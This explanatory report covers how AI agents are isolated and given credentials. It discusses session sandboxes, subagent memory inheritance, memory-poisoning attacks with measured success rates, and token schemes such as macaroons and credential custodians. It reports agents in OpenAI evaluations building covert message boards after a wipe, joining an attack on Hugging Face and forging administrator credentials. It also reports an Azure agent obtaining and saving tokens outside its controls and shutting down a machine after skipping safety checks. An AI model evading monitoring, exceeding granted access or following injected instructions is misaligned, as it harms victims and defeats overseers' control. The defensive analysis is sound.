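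Zhan and colleagues also describe an unplanned case of spread from July 2026. In OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had legitimate credentials for a shared package repository, a store of software components, and used it as a message board. Monitoring flagged this, but the run continued because the significance of the activity wasn't apparent. OpenAI later halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A list of the agents' permissions would have shown the message board only as access to a package repository.

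## Does a separate session for each task stop a compromise from carrying over?

Separate sessions stop a compromise from carrying over only if they share nothing an attacker can write to. The sessions of OpenAI's agents failed that condition because they shared a package repository, which the agents used as a message board. Current products separate running programs, files and network access fairly well, but they are worse at separating the text that steers the model, which sits in its context and long-term memory.

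### Five layers of a session

| Layer | What a separate session provides | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Processes and kernel | Its own running programs, sometimes on its own operating-system kernel | Hostile code in one task interferes with another task's programs or takes over the host computer |
| Files | A fresh working folder, deleted afterwards | A planted file waits for a later task to open it |
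| Network | Its own list of permitted destinations | The agent sends data to the attacker's server or contacts agents in other sessions |
| Model context | An empty context at the start | Instructions in one task's documents steer the next task |
| Long-term memory | No stored memory, or one that other tasks can't write to | A stored instruction loads again in later sessions |

Isolating one layer does little to protect the others. If the invented firm ran the mail reader and the ledger agent on separate computers but let both open the same shared folder, the hostile email would still reach the month-end closing. NemoClaw had a strong sandbox, but all its users shared the context inside it.

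Some coding agents separate the first three layers for every task. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software built around models, describes agents in the style of OpenAI's Codex that run each task in its own cloud sandbox. Each sandbox has its own snapshot of the files, restricted network access and a quota of computing resources.

### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

A container gives a group of programs its own view of the files, processes and network, but all the containers on a computer share one kernel, the core of the operating system. Hostile code that exploits a flaw in that kernel can escape its container and reach the others.

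gVisor, an open-source system from Google, puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the real one. It handles most of the container's requests itself, which leaves hostile code fewer ways to attack the host. A microVM goes further. It has a complete kernel of its own, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart.

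Wu, Liao and Gu (2026) explain in *Tide* that cloud platforms favour microVMs because one computer may run agents for many customers, and a shared kernel is too weak a boundary between them. But microVMs can waste memory. An agent is nearly idle while it waits for the model, then suddenly needs a lot of memory when it runs a tool, and the host often can't reclaim that memory afterwards. In Wu and colleagues' system, the virtual machine identifies the memory that the host can take back. This reduced the memory in use by 34% to 45% across three coding agents and added 1% to 5% to the running time.

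A microVM surrounds the whole task, including all of its agents, so like any shared sandbox, it doesn't protect those agents from one another. In Wu and colleagues' design, a parent and its subagents also share one region of memory inside the microVM.

### Anthropic's three patterns

In May 2026 Anthropic described three ways of containing its Claude models, each suited to a different product.

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container can't access the user's computer, and its files last for one session. A compromised session can therefore do little damage and leaves no files behind, but Claude can't work on the user's own files or keep a workspace between sessions.

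Claude Code runs on the developer's machine, in a sandbox built from operating system features. Inside the sandbox it can read files and can write within the project folder, but it has no network access by default. A more privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it. A persuasive injection, or a user tired of approval prompts, can cause that process to run a command without the sandbox.

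Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge a shell command. It uses a full virtual machine on the user's computer, with its own kernel, files and processes. The virtual machine can access only a settings folder and the folder that the user selects, and the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. The selected folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete.

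Anthropic first ran Cowork's whole agent inside the virtual machine, but any start-up failure made the product unusable. It then moved the agent's control loop outside and kept code execution inside. It also moved out the local tool servers, the programs that connect Claude to other software on the computer. The virtual machine still confines code that Claude writes, but the tool servers are now as unrestricted as other installed software.

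Only the claude.ai container discards its files after each session. Claude Code and Cowork work in folders the user keeps, so a file planted in one session will still be there in the next. Claude Code also used to read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder, so a downloaded project could run its author's commands at start-up. Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the user had consented, and Claude Code now waits for the user to agree before reading these settings. Anthropic found that established components such as gVisor and the hypervisors held up, but the software it had written around them failed.

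### What a subagent inherits

Containers and virtual machines separate one task from another. Within a task, the orchestrator creates subagents, and the framework (the software that runs the agents) determines how much of the orchestrator's context they receive. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, distinguish three modes of inheritance. Let m(a) be the parent's memory, which includes its conversation and anything it can retrieve, and let m(b) be the subagent's memory when it starts:

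- Full inheritance: m(b) may contain anything in m(a).
- Partial inheritance: m(b) may contain only σ(a, b), the part of m(a) that the parent selects for this subagent.
- No inheritance: m(b) contains nothing from m(a), and the subagent starts with only its instructions and its task.

Suppose the orchestrator's memory contains a hostile text ε, and the framework copies the whole memory each time an agent creates another. Every subagent the orchestrator creates from then on has ε in its memory and passes it to its own subagents. A single injection at depth 0 therefore reaches every later descendant, at any depth.

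By this argument, every descendant receives the text, but some may not obey it. Copying also spreads the text only down the chain. If the hostile email compromises the mail reader at depth 1, the text is copied to the mail reader's subagents, but the attacker needs another route, such as the mail reader's report, to reach the orchestrator.

Cai and colleagues tested inheritance in OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Pirch and colleagues also attacked. They kept most of the default settings but switched on command-line access. In one experiment, they told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn", then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history. When a message to the subagent contained the word, it read out the file, although nobody had given it that rule. The experiment shows that subagents can inherit instructions, but the rule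 was harmless and came from the user, so it doesn't show how often a hostile instruction would carry over.

By default, OpenClaw gives a subagent every tool except the few that manage sessions. In a second experiment, Cai and colleagues created a subagent for a job that didn't involve running programs, then told it to run a disguised program. The subagent ran it and also set it to start whenever the user logged in, and the framework didn't block either action. An inherited instruction is much more dangerous when the subagent also has tools its job doesn't require.

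In a test of stale information, the main agent checked that a shared file contained the word "SAFE" and recorded the result. Meanwhile, a subagent changed the file to "COMPROMISED". Nothing alerted the main agent, and its record continued to vouch for the file. (Another experiment, on whether one subagent can shut down another, belongs with the question of cutting agents off.)

Cai and colleagues repeated the attacks with models from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and all five reproduced the core behaviour. They conclude that the fault lies in the framework, so changing the model brings no meaningful improvement. This is convincing for copied memory and excess tools, because ordinary software passes on both. It is less convincing for what an agent does with them, which still depends on the model, and Cai and colleagues don't report how often each model acted on what it inherited.

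Two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, were less exposed. Their subagents start from a prompt written for their role, do one job and return the result. Hostile text in the parent's memory reaches them only if it gets into that prompt, though a compromised parent can write it there. Hermes also asks the user to confirm commands that contain certain keywords. Cai and colleagues attribute most of the difference to missing features rather than deliberate security. Neither framework enforces the limit on what subagents inherit, so a later version could lose the protection by adding a new way to share context.

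### Why cleaning the parent doesn't clean its children

A subagent inherits a copy of its parent's memory, and later changes to the original don't reach the copy. Suppose the invoice orchestrator creates the ledger agent at 10:00 and passes on everything it has read, including the hostile email. At 10:05 a scanner deletes the hostile text from the orchestrator's memory, but the ledger agent still has its copy of the text and may keep following it. Legitimate corrections get lost in the same way. If the clerk tells the orchestrator at 10:05 to stop dealing with a supplier, the ledger agent doesn't receive that instruction.

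Cai and colleagues derived this result from their model but did not test it directly, since their experiment with stale information used a shared file. The reasoning is sound for any framework that copies memory once and never updates it. Copying less memory makes it less likely that the copy includes the hostile text, but any hostile text that is copied stays there.

They propose two repairs. One is to select memory by role. The framework divides the parent's memory into segments and gives each a sensitivity label, such as "public", "task-local" or "privileged". A new subagent receives only the segments that its role is cleared to see:

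m(b) = { segments s in m(a) : label(s) ≤ clearance(role of b) }

The joke-teller would not have inherited the "popcorn" rule, because that rule would have carried a label reserving it for the main agent's task.

The method depends on correct labels, and Cai and colleagues leave assigning them to future work. If a model chooses the labels, an attacker can try to influence the choice through hostile text. If ordinary software assigns them by source, an attacker has less influence, but the labels don't show whether the text is hostile. Even perfect sensitivity labels wouldn't protect the ledger agent, because it needs clearance to see invoices and the attack is inside one.

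The framework's other repair, for stale copies, is a shared revision log that agents can add to but not edit. When the orchestrator withdraws a segment, it adds an entry to the log. Before a subagent uses a segment it inherited at time t0, it checks the log for a later entry revoking that segment. In the example, the ledger agent would find the 10:05 entry and disregard the email.

Someone still has to detect the hostile text before the orchestrator can revoke it, and an attacker who controls the orchestrator can leave the log unchanged. Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may respond unpredictably when it is told that its information is out of date. They would prefer the framework to reject any action based on a revoked segment. That works well for a file with a version number but is much harder for text in the model's context, because the framework can't easily trace an action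 to the parts of the context that led to it, and can't identify which of the subagent's own notes repeat the revoked text. A cruder remedy is to stop every subagent created since the injection and start again from clean contexts, which loses their unfinished work.

### Separate contexts within one task

Hostile text that enters an agent's context usually stays there until the task ends, and the model rereads it at every step. In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often attacks succeeded on tasks in which an undefended agent made four rounds of tool calls. The success rate was 60.5% when the hostile text arrived in the first round, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and zero in the fourth. Part of this decline is probably because the agent has fewer steps left to act on text that arrives late.

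One remedy is to give each tool call its own context. The main agent creates a worker, which makes the call, reads the raw result and returns only values in a format fixed in advance. Ordinary code checks the format, and the worker's context never enters the main agent's. This separation alone cut the attack success rate to 2.19%. With two further checks on the workers, the rate fell to 0.78% on the AgentDojo test, and the agent completed 64.4% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% for an undefended agent. A false value in the correct format would still get through, as with any report in fixed fields.

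A drawback of narrow contexts is that an agent may see too little of a task to notice that it is harmful. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful browser tasks to systems built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A single agent completed 10% of them. When an orchestrator divided the work among specialists, each responsible for certain kinds of action, such as clicking or filling in forms, the system completed 31% with four specialists and 38% with two.

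The effect depends on how the work is divided. An orchestrator with one subagent to carry out its plan completed only 5% of the browser tasks. On 44 harmful desktop tasks, the completion rate rose from 4.5% for a single agent to 9.1% with four specialists, a difference of about two tasks. Newer models may also be better at recognising a harmful fragment. But the invoice example shows the risk, because a payment agent that receives only an account number and an amount can't notice that the email they came from looked strange.

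### Long-term memory as the main route between sessions

Many agents save notes about their work and load the relevant ones at the start of later sessions. An attacker who gets hostile text into these notes doesn't need to break out of a container, because the agent carries the text into later sessions.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works. They gave an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna a series of tasks, each starting with an empty context. After each task, a memory system processed the record and stored the information it selected as useful. Before the next task, it retrieved whatever seemed relevant. The attacker added one hostile text to a tool result in the first session and did nothing more, so any later effect had to pass through memory.

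In 93 series of tasks from a single field, such as banking or travel, a basic hostile text influenced at least one later task in 15% to 46% of the series, depending on the memory system. Yang and colleagues then had another model refine the text for each system, using feedback from practice runs. The refined texts had these effects:

| Memory system | Series in which the system stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | Series with at least one such task |
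|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |

Graphiti stored the text every time but retrieved it much less often, because it returns short facts about how things are related instead of whole records. Designers can therefore reduce the danger by changing what memory returns as well as what it stores.

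A session that looks clean can still contaminate later ones. With Graphiti, the refined text made the agent misbehave in 4% of runs during the session where it arrived, but affected a later task in 30% of runs. A firm that checked only the mail reader's original session for misbehaviour would miss most of these cases.

Hostile text can also spread within memory, because when an agent follows a stored instruction, the record of what it did can be saved as a new entry. In A-MEM, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved hostile content retrieved at least one entry that had been written or altered after the original attack. Deleting the original entry is therefore not enough, just as cleaning the orchestrator doesn't clean its running subagents.

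A memory full of ordinary material gives some protection. Yang and colleagues ran another test in which the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations and the tasks came from four different fields. The share of later tasks affected fell to between 0% and 5.3%. Letta, which had the highest share in the earlier test, had no affected tasks. But with Memora, the attack still influenced at least one later task in 45% of the series, so a firm can't rely on ordinary material to stop the attack.

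A false memory is much more likely to reach a later session if the new task is related to it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, planted false memories about the user in six models from the first half of 2026. When a later agent task was related to the false memory, the memory system retrieved it in 94% to 98% of cases. Once it was in the context, the models acted on it 60% to 89% of the time. For unrelated tasks, the system retrieved it in only 13% to 18% of cases. At the invented firm, the month-end closing is closely related to the invoices, so the memory system would very likely retrieve a false note that a supplier has changed banks.

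The models differed most in how often they stored the false memory. When the memory was meant to change what an agent did, GPT-5.4 saved it 97% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 6.5%. Instructions not to save memories from outside documents helped some models more than others. In tests with false memories about preferences and beliefs, one carefully tuned set of instructions reduced the rate for Kimi-K2.6 to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to those instructions raised it to 64.6%. The same instructions kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at zero even against the adapted attack.

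*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) likewise found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory attacks. Its attacks succeeded about half the time on average across two agents, and more often when an agent read and wrote memory readily. Agents are vulnerable because they retrieve entries without checking where they came from, so they later treat a claim from a stranger's email as something they already know.

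### Resetting state and checking what is kept

The surest way to close this route is to keep nothing from one task to the next. In their experiments, Pirch and colleagues returned the virtual machine to a clean snapshot before each attack so that no earlier attack could influence the result. A firm could do the same before each task, but its agents would also lose useful knowledge, such as the fact that a certain supplier always sends its invoices in two parts.

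ElBendary (2026), in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*, proposes resetting by default and making exceptions only after a check. Each run through a business process handles one case, such as one job application, and ends with a reset to the last known good state. For the invented firm, this would mean one session per invoice, so a hostile invoice could no longer change what the mail reader reports about the other nineteen. To keep what it has learned, an agent submits the plan it followed. A separate verifier compares the plan with a log of what the agent did, and only a matching plan enters long-term memory.

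The proposal rests on reasoning and hasn't been tested in experiments. It assumes that the reset works and that no agent can alter the log. Current coding agents don't meet the second condition, since all three that Li and colleagues tested accepted forged entries in their saved sessions. The check also confirms only that the plan accurately describes what happened. If the mail reader follows a hostile instruction and reports this accurately, the plan matches the log and goes into memory. ElBendary accepts that other parts of the system have to stop the hostile action first.

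*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the effects of an agent's work before they become permanent. The paper argues that isolation is necessary but not sufficient, because it determines where software can stop an action but not which actions to stop. The system runs the agent in a microVM and lets it change temporary files freely. Changes to anything that outlives the session, such as the user's project folder, go into a staging area that only the agent can see. Fixed rules decide clear cases immediately. In other cases, the agent keeps working with the staged version, and a second language model or a person later decides whether to keep the change.

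The delay is useful because an attack often looks like normal work at first. In Hempel and colleagues' example, an online guide leads a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so the system holds the change instead of rejecting it. When the script runs, it tries to send the user's private key to an outsider. The rules block the transfer, and the second model then discards the script.

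On AgentDojo, the system reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks, about as many as without the defence. A stricter version that immediately refused every doubtful change was no more secure, within the margin of error, and completed only 42.7% of the tasks. Waiting for more evidence works best when the attack's effects appear before the session ends. A false note about a supplier's bank account might well pass the review, because it does no harm until the ledger agent reads it at the end of the month.

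## What changes when every subagent has its own credential?

A session boundary keeps hostile text out of an agent's context. If the text gets in anyway, the agent's credential determines what the attacker can do. If the false note about a supplier's bank account reaches the ledger agent at the end of the month, the attacker gains all 60 tool actions with the shared credential, but only 5 if the ledger agent has its own. Separate credentials also reduce the damage from theft, because a stolen one gives access to less and engineers can make each credential work only for the agent that received it.

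### From the clerk's login to the mail server

The clerk starts the invoice run by signing in. The firm's token service then gives the orchestrator a token that covers the 10 actions the job needs, names the clerk as the source of the authority and expires at noon. The orchestrator doesn't perform these actions itself, but it can't pass on authority it doesn't have, so its token is the most valuable one in the chain.

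The mail reader then has to prove which program it is. SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity (the identity of a running program rather than a person), lets it do this without a stored password, which anyone able to read the settings file could copy. Software on the host computer examines the new program from outside, checking details such as its container image and system account. If these match the firm's register, the program receives a short-lived certificate in the name "mail reader" and a matching private key. The identity service replaces both automatically before they expire.

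The certificate identifies the program but doesn't show what the model has read, so a compromised mail reader still gets one. Two subagents running in one process may also look identical from outside and get the same identity, which is one reason separate credentials depend on separate sessions. Surapani and colleagues stress that knowing which agent sent a request doesn't establish that the agent is allowed to take the requested action.

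The mail reader gets its permission through a token exchange, a standard the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020 as RFC 8693. The token service checks the orchestrator's token and the mail reader's proof of identity, then issues the mail reader a new token. With this token, the mail reader can act for the clerk, but it can take only 3 actions and only at the mail service.

By default this is a bearer credential, so anyone who steals it can use it. To prevent that, the token service can include a fingerprint of the mail reader's key in the token, and the mail service can then reject a copied token from anyone who lacks the private key. There are two common ways to check the fingerprint. In mutual TLS, both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates, and the mail service compares the mail reader's certificate with the fingerprint. In DPoP (Demonstrating Proof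 of Possession), the mail reader signs a short statement for each request, giving the address, the time and a unique number. The statement travels with the request, so DPoP still works when a proxy between the mail reader and the mail service terminates the encrypted connection.

However, an attacker using prompt injection doesn't need to steal a key. If they control the mail reader's output, they can have the mail reader make the calls itself with the right key.

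Short token lifetimes have a similar weakness. They limit how long a thief can use a stolen token, but they do little against an attacker who is already steering the agent. An agent that makes a call every two seconds can make 300 calls before a 10-minute token expires.

Suppose the hostile email tells the mail reader to change a supplier's bank details. The enforcement point checks the token's signature, its expiry, whether anyone has withdrawn it, whether the caller has the matching key, and whether the token covers the action. Only the last check fails, so the enforcement point refuses the call. If the email instead tells the mail reader to reply with the contents of another message, all five checks pass and the enforcement point allows the call.

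### How a macaroon prevents widening

Token exchange requires contacting the central service at every handover. Macaroons, a token format that Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the holder add restrictions to a token without contacting anyone. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions (caveats) and a signature that links them in a chain.

The signature uses HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a text and returns a code of fixed length. Anyone with the key and the text can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. Let K be a root key that only the firm's token service and enforcement point know. The mail reader's macaroon is built up like this:

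s₀ = HMAC(K, "invoice run for the clerk")

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only search, open, reply")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "expires at 10:15")

Each code becomes the key for the next step. The mail reader receives all three texts but only the last code, s₂. If it starts a subagent to search the inbox, it can add a caveat by computing s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "only search"). It then gives the subagent the four texts and s₃, and keeps s₂ to itself.

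The enforcement point has K, so it can recompute the chain from the texts and compare the result with the signature it received. If the subagent deletes "only search", the computation ends at s₂, which doesn't match s₃. To make the shorter version valid, the subagent would have to recover s₂ from s₃, which would require inverting HMAC. Rewording a caveat fails for the same reason. The subagent can add "only release a transfer" and compute a valid signature, but the resulting credential permits nothing, because every caveat must hold at once and no action satisfies them all.

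This protection fails if the subagent can get the earlier code, s₂, for example because the mail reader saved it in a shared folder. A plain macaroon is also a bearer credential unless a caveat ties it to a key. An attacker who takes over the enforcement point gets K and can create any token. Biscuit, a newer format that also lets holders narrow tokens, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to create one.

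### Recording a chain and narrowing it

A token can record everyone who handled a task without restricting any of them. Under RFC 8693, the mail reader's token can show that the mail reader is acting for the clerk and that the orchestrator came before it, which helps an investigator later. But the standard leaves the scope of each new token to the token service's own rules, so a firm could record every handover correctly and still allow all 60 actions in every token.

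The standard also tells services to base their decisions on the current actor and to treat earlier actors only as information. A rule such as "don't release a transfer if the mail reader supplied the account number" therefore needs another mechanism.

Macaroons, by contrast, enforce each restriction, but a plain macaroon doesn't show who added which caveat, since any holder can add one. A firm that wants both limits and accountability has to combine the two methods.

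Narrowing also sets only an upper limit, so someone still has to choose which of the orchestrator's 10 actions the mail reader gets. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes systems that choose automatically by comparing the meaning of the task with the available permissions. One of these, CAPMAS, puts the chosen permissions into a macaroon. The cryptography stops a subagent from widening its scope later, but it can't correct a scope that was too wide from the start. If a model chooses the scope, hostile text in the task description may influence its choice.

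### Four threats and eight requirements

*Delegation Without Trust*, published by Dantuluri and Sundi in August 2026, examines how much of this protection common agent software provides. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents' access, so they have a commercial interest in finding a gap. Their test assumes that the attacker controls everything the model outputs. A secure system must still keep the agent within the authority it received, make a stolen credential useless elsewhere and leave a record of who authorised each action.

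They consider four threats. The first is the confused deputy. The second is token theft, in which an attacker copies a credential and uses it from another place. The third is privilege escalation, in which injected text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions its task doesn't need. The fourth is a compromised subagent whose authority is broader than its job.

They derive eight requirements from these. The table shows which existing standards they think can fully meet each one. It covers OAuth, which lets people give an app limited access to an account; OpenID Connect, which adds user login to OAuth; and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools.

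| Requirement | Standards that can meet it fully |
|---|---|
| Trace authority at every handover to a person's grant | Token Exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Narrow authority at each handover and never widen it | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Bind each credential to its holder | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Issue credentials with a short life | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, Token Exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Replace keys and secrets automatically | SPIFFE |
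| Withdraw authority and tell the enforcement points promptly | None |
| Keep a complete log that reveals tampering | None |
| Decide on access outside the model | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

The last row gives the standards too much credit. Dantuluri and Sundi add that none of the standards requires a firm to make access decisions outside the model, so a firm can adopt one and still let the agent decide. They consider this requirement the most important, since a hijacked model that controls access will grant it.

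The main difficulty is combining the protocols. Token Exchange and mutual-TLS binding have been IETF standards since 2020 and DPoP since 2023, while OAuth 2.1 was still a draft in 2026. Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard that specifies how to issue, at every handover, a short-lived token that has narrower permissions than its parent, is bound to the subagent and is checked outside the model. Each firm therefore has to work out the combination itself.

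### What common frameworks provide

Dantuluri and Sundi examined three agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and MCP's authorisation rules. In their default settings, the three frameworks met none of the eight requirements and prevented none of the four threats. If a compromised agent requests a tool that its task doesn't need, the framework runs the tool.

The evidence is strongest for LangGraph, because Dantuluri and Sundi ran a real LangGraph program, with a fixed script in place of the model, and the unauthorised calls went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that runs tools. None of the three is presented as an authorisation system, and developers can add their own checks, so the result describes the frameworks' default behaviour. In separate research that Dantuluri and Sundi cite, Mellafe Zuvic likewise found that LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and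 the Stripe Agent Toolkit don't recheck each call's details by default.

MCP partly protects against stolen tokens. Under the July 2026 version of its rules, a token works only at the server it was issued for, expires soon and is checked by software outside the model. But the rules don't narrow authority from one agent to the next, and Dantuluri and Sundi rate MCP as vulnerable to the other three threats. Their ratings for MCP are a little uncertain, because one of their tables gives it partial credit for replacing keys and withdrawing authority but none for logging, while another does the reverse.

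Many MCP servers don't follow the rules. In a survey cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, H. Zhou and colleagues found that more than 40% of 7,973 live servers offered their tools without any authentication. All 119 OAuth-enabled servers they tested had at least one authentication flaw.

### The broker and the attacks on it

To show that the existing pieces can work together, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker in about 160 lines of Python. It issues the tokens and acts as the enforcement point. Each agent has a SPIFFE-style identity, and the chain starts with a token for the user's grant. At every handover, the broker issues a narrower, short-lived token bound to the receiving agent, and only that agent can pass it on. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token and logs the chain. Revoking a token also disables the tokens issued from it.

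They first ran the four threats against a simple system in which all agents shared one broad credential and the model decided what was allowed. All four attacks succeeded there, but the broker blocked them all. They then tried 11 attacks on the broker itself, including forging a token, removing or widening a caveat, binding a stolen token to another agent, passing on a token that belonged to someone else and using an expired one. The broker resisted all 11 and also rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens.

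Testing 200,000 random guesses can reveal a bug in the code that reads tokens, but it provides almost no evidence about how the system would handle a skilled attacker. With a typical 256-bit signature, the chance that any of the guesses would be right is less than 1 in 10⁷¹. The 11 targeted attacks are better evidence, although the designers chose them and haven't released the code. The tests didn't use a live model or connect the broker to any of the frameworks. VotalAI's commercial product uses different components, so these results don't show how well it works.

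The claim to have blocked the confused deputy is also only partly right. The broker checks whether an agent's token permits an action, so it would stop the mail reader from releasing a transfer but not the payment agent from paying a false invoice.

### Keeping the credential away from the agent

The firm can leave the mail reader's credential with a custodian, software that checks each of the agent's requests and makes the call itself. The mail reader never holds the credential, so it can't leak it. This arrangement also works with an older service that accepts only an all-purpose key, because the custodian can apply limits that the service doesn't offer.

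Zhou and Zhang describe two research systems of this kind. MiniScope makes calls on the agent's behalf during a session without revealing the reusable credentials. SUDP ties the user's approval to an exact description of one operation, and its custodian carries out only that operation. In the invented firm, the clerk might approve a payment of €4,200 to one account. A compromised payment agent couldn't then change the amount or the account number, although the clerk might still have approved a false one.

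Microsoft uses a custodian in its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (2026), by Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, describes a failure that led to the design. During an early test, the agent's access token for GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, expired. The agent worked out how to request a new one, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the resulting tokens for later use. Without any attacker involved, it had obtained a credential that the software around it was supposed to control.

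In the current design, the agent's reasoning runs in one environment, and its tools and any code it writes run in a separate microVM. When a tool such as git requests a credential, it gets a handle, a string that is useless by itself. A proxy outside the microVM replaces the handle with a real, short-lived credential as the request leaves. Each handle works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. A handle for saving changes to one branch of a repository won't work on another repository or give administrator rights. Existing tools don't need to be rewritten, because they request credentials in their usual way.

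This prevents the agent from taking the working credential, but secrets can also appear in ordinary data. In another incident, the agent found a password or key in a customer's code, repeated it in its report, and stored it in memory with a reminder to leave it alone. Microsoft was testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model sees them. Microsoft's documentation for the product nonetheless calls credential theft "structurally impossible", which is true, at most, of the credentials that the proxy manages.

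Anthropic's Claude Cowork combines a custodian with a narrow token. The user's credentials stay in the host computer's keychain, the operating system's password store, and the virtual machine gets a more limited token for each session. Anthropic can withdraw this token without affecting the user's credentials. Because each token covers a whole session, it separates one task from another but not the subagents within a task.

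An agent may also use a credential that the firm never gave it. The attack that uploaded a Cowork user's documents used the attacker's own account key, so protecting the user's credentials didn't help. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session's token. It put the proxy inside the virtual machine because, at its servers, the malicious upload looked like any other customer's request. A custodian therefore has to block unknown credentials as well as protect its own.

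Custodians have drawbacks too. They concentrate many valuable credentials in one place, and they must be able to distinguish small changes from large ones in each service's requests. The agent can also still misuse whatever they permit. Azure SRE Agent once used valid authority to shut down a virtual machine after only three of five required safety checks, because the logging service had failed and the situation resembled an earlier one in which shutting down had been safe.

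### What reachable credentials did in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by about 700 of OpenAI's agents shows how credentials can let an attacker with access to one machine reach many others. The credentials the agents found affected how far they got, much as they would in a delegation chain, although these agents weren't a delegation chain in a company's product and OpenAI had reduced some of their safeguards for the tests.

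Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder started on a machine that processes datasets, collected credentials for cloud services and computer clusters, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents took credentials for databases, messaging, code and cloud services from machines in four regions. A program that processes datasets probably doesn't need most of those credentials.

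One agent found 14 publicly exposed credentials that allowed changes to Hugging Face accounts, and it shared them with the other agents. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI said that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

The agents could share credentials because a bearer credential works for any agent that has it. If each credential had been bound to its holder, other agents could not have used it without also obtaining the matching key. Tailscale, whose networking software Hugging Face used, says in *Tailscale in the Hugging Face intrusion* that an agent used a stolen Tailscale key. It suggests that workload identity federation could have reduced the risk. With this method, a program proves its identity to get a short-lived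 credential instead of storing a long-lasting key.

Nobody can say how much smaller the incident would have been with better credentials, because the agents also exploited software flaws and took control of whole machines. An attacker with full control of a machine can usually use the identity of any program running on it. Binding would therefore have made credentials harder to share, but it wouldn't have stopped the agents from using them on the machines where they found them. Narrower credentials would still have helped by limiting what each captured machine could reach.

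### Where separate credentials fall short

**Stolen identity proofs.** As Dantuluri and Sundi had expected, their broker failed one more test by accepting a stolen token when the attacker also presented the victim's proof of identity. Binding a token to a key protects the token only while the key is secret, so the key should be kept where the agent's tools and code can't read it. A stolen signing key is worse, because the attacker can use it to create new credentials. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents obtained an internal service's signing key and forged administrator credentials.

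**Shared service accounts.** Many business systems don't recognise individual agents. If the firm's ledger software accepts only one account for all automated access, a custodian can limit the ledger agent to its 5 actions, but anyone who gets the account's password can bypass those limits. The ledger's own log will also show the same account no matter which agent made a change.

Azure SRE Agent has a related weakness. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* explains that each agent has one managed identity, an account that Azure creates and maintains for it. The customer chooses either "Reader" or "Privileged" permissions for groups of resources. A handle may permit only one operation, but the identity behind it can have much broader rights, so the proxy has to enforce the handle's limit on every request. If the identity lacks a permission, the agent can ask the user to approve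 the action and then carry it out with the user's credentials. The safety of this step depends on the user's judgement, and Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests.

Several people may also share one agent. If it acts under the same identity for all of them, someone with few rights can ask it to do things they couldn't do themselves. Microsoft's answer is to set up the agent's tools, memory and credentials according to the role of the person asking, before the model starts to reason. Anthropic considers it unsettled whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user, and suspects the answer will be a mixture. It points to a project on agent identity and authorisation at NIST, which also published the zero-trust guide.

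A credential can only be as precise as the permissions a service offers. Zhou and Zhang note that both MCP and Agent-to-Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, standardise only coarse scopes. Suppose the firm's mail service offers just two permissions, "read mail" and "send mail". The mail reader needs both, so it can read the whole inbox and write to anyone. To limit it to this week's invoices and their senders, the firm has to put its own check in front of the mail service.

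What a permission allows can also change. Microsoft found that an MCP server could quietly expand what its tools did after a customer had approved them, and the protocol had no way to detect this. The agent's credential would still name the same tool, but the tool could do more.

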